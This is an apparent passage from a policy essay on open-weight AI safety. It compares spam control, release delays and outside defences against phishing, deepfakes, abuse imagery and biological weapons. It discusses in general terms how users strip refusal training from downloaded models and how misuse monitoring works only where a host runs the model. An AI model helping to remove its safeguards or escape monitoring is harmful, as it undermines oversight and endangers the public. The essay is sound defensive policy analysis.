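The history of spam supports Narayanan and Kapoor less directly than their example suggests. In their 2025 essay, they list email filters, browser protections, operating system security and user training as defences against phishing, all of which work at or near the victim. But spam control also relied on measures at the source, such as closing open relays and disconnecting McColo. Nobody can say how much each kind of measure contributed, so the history doesn't show that receivers would have contained spam by themselves.

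The history of email also doesn't show what controlling the spammers' software would have added, because nobody seriously tried it. Even the measures taken at the source were what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance.

In 1998 Sendmail began refusing open relaying by default, which was the closest email came to a safeguard built into software. Operators could still run an open relay if they wanted one, but most people with open relays had been careless rather than criminal, and the safer default helped them. Refusal training in an open-weight model probably works similarly, restraining honest and casual users but not anyone determined to remove it.

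Companies that host open-weight models for customers could help police agents, much as internet providers helped control spam by blocking port 25. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2024 that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Such standards would cover customers who rent access to a model, but not people who run one on their own machines.

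### What survives a download

Eric Rescorla, the engineer who argued for anonymous browsing in the debate over Web Bot Auth, gives a different reason for relying on outside defences. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, Rescorla (2026) argues that developers cannot prevent sophisticated users from misusing open models, so policy has to focus on the effects of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model lacks the context to recognise phishing. If Rescorla is right, even an open model that recognised phishing perfectly would not solve the problem, because the user could remove its refusals.

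| Control | Closed model | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Deters casual misuse, though users find ways round it | Users can remove it or download an altered copy |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring of use | The developer can review an account's whole history | Possible only where a host runs the model |
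| Withdrawal of access | The developer can close an account or retire the model | Impossible, because the copies remain |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Limits what the model knows | Still helps, but retraining can undo it |

Losing the ability to monitor use matters more than it may seem. Hundreds of requests from one account may reveal a pattern, even though a single request for a persuasive email reveals very little. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into the model.

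Getting a model without refusals takes little skill, since others have already removed them. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately retrained to lack safeguards. He estimates that selecting training data more carefully makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to such tampering. But current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, each a small adjustment to the model. A model that resists today's methods may also fail against better ones later, when its developer can no longer take it back.

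Some developers release open-weight models with content filters, according to AISI. The filters help honest operators avoid accidents. For agents, Rescorla recommends assuming that the model will behave as badly as possible and limiting what the surrounding software lets it do. That is sound advice for a company like OpenAI, whose agents caused unintended harm, but a criminal has no reason to follow it.

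### Should developers delay release?

The developer of an open-weight model has full control over its release date. Waiting preserves the choice of whether to publish, because release cannot be undone.

A delay also lets defenders use a new capability before attackers have it. Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. If anyone could have downloaded Mythos at the same time, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before Mozilla fixed them. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers for this reason, which would make a head start more valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, wrote in 2025 that advances in automated bug-finding tended to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first.

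Several proposals would make a model's release depend on how well prepared society is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for openness where developers and governments can manage the risks, and for investment in public readiness. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for a tiered assessment of whether a model with given capabilities is safe to release under current conditions.

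How much a delay helps depends on how long defenders need:

```
months of exposure = months defenders need − months of head start
                     (or zero, if the head start is longer)
```

Delaying the release of open-weight models helps much more with a repair that is already under way than with a general weakness. Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, and defenders can start work as soon as the closed model appears. A software company that needs six months to find and fix its flaws would be exposed for two months, and delaying the open-weight model by another two months would eliminate that exposure. For a hospital that needs three years to replace old equipment, the same delay would only reduce the exposure from 32 months to 30. These repair times are invented, but the contrast is realistic.

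The head start also ends as soon as one capable developer publishes, even if the others wait. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models covers certain closed models and apparently no open ones, and that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so American developers could achieve little by waiting alone.

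In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on delay. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, so they expect restrictions to gain a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to license models and restrict both open weights and remote access to capable closed models. Developers and honest users would bear most of the burden, and the controls would probably grow as AI improved. They point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

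They also call this approach brittle, because a country that relies on keeping AI scarce will have no other defences if a technical advance suddenly makes powerful models cheap to train. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and would build it through measures such as security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids.

But they accept that well-run evaluations before release could give defenders useful time, so they object mainly to making delay the principal defence. They also admit that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the American government has been bad at providing. This weakens both sides' arguments, because if nobody uses a delay to repair anything, it only postpones the harm.

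Restricted access can hurt defenders too. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* reports that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models most capable of hacking, and argues that nobody drawing up such a list can predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models against its intruders and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a long delay in their release might have left Hugging Face with weaker tools. But the attackers were closed models, so the case reveals little about the damage open ones could do.

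A short delay therefore seems worthwhile when a developer finds a specific danger and defenders with access to the model are already working on the repair. The case for long or indefinite delays is much weaker for ordinary cybercrime, because other developers are unlikely to wait.

### Harms that no service can refuse

Outside services can stop a harm only if it passes through them and they can recognise it. The table draws partly on the cases that Rescorla discusses:

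| Harm | Who could intervene | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and payment fraud | Mailbox providers, browser makers, banks | Convincing requests from hijacked accounts |
| A cloned voice that asks a relative for money | Telephone carriers, banks | Calls from unfamiliar or unverified numbers |
| Sexual images of real people, posted online | Social networks, app stores | Images on specialised sites |
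| Sexual images of children, made on a private computer | Nobody while someone is making them | The offence itself |
| An attack on a flawed server | The server's owner, by repairing it | Attacks that come before the repair |
| A biological weapon | Suppliers of materials and made-to-order DNA | Materials that are easy to obtain elsewhere |

Abuse imagery shows the problem most clearly. According to Casper, offenders prefer to make it with open models because they can work offline, where there are few opportunities for moderation. Outside services can therefore do very little about Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest exception, and users who download a model can strip out its refusals. A platform may still catch an image if the offender later shares it, but the usual detection tools compare images with a database of known ones and would not recognise a new one. Developers' decisions before release,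 including their choice of training data, matter more here than for phishing, but they cannot affect models that people have already downloaded.

Even visible services can be hard to police. Mr. Deepfakes, a website known for sexual images made without consent, closed after press coverage of its users and the passage of an American law. Rescorla cites research indicating that the activity moved to other sites instead of declining. He still expects strict rules on mainstream platforms to reduce the volume, because they make such images harder to produce and share. That would partly contain the problem, as filters did with spam.

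An attack on a server passes through a system that could in principle refuse it, but a flawed server may accept the request that compromises it, as the Medicare breach showed.

For biological weapons, the answer depends on what holds attackers back. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about pathogens is already online and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. If so, suppliers could provide much of the protection by screening customers. Rescorla agrees that most defences will have to be physical, but he notes that many starting materials are readily available and that laboratory technique is a real obstacle. He also cites evidence that AI models can outperform experts at answering questions about such techniques. If skill is the main barrier, a model that teaches it removes a protection that suppliers cannot restore. Because one success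 could kill very many people, even a leak rate as low as Gmail's would be too high. The case for holding back an open-weight model is strongest here, even if the delay lasts only a few months.
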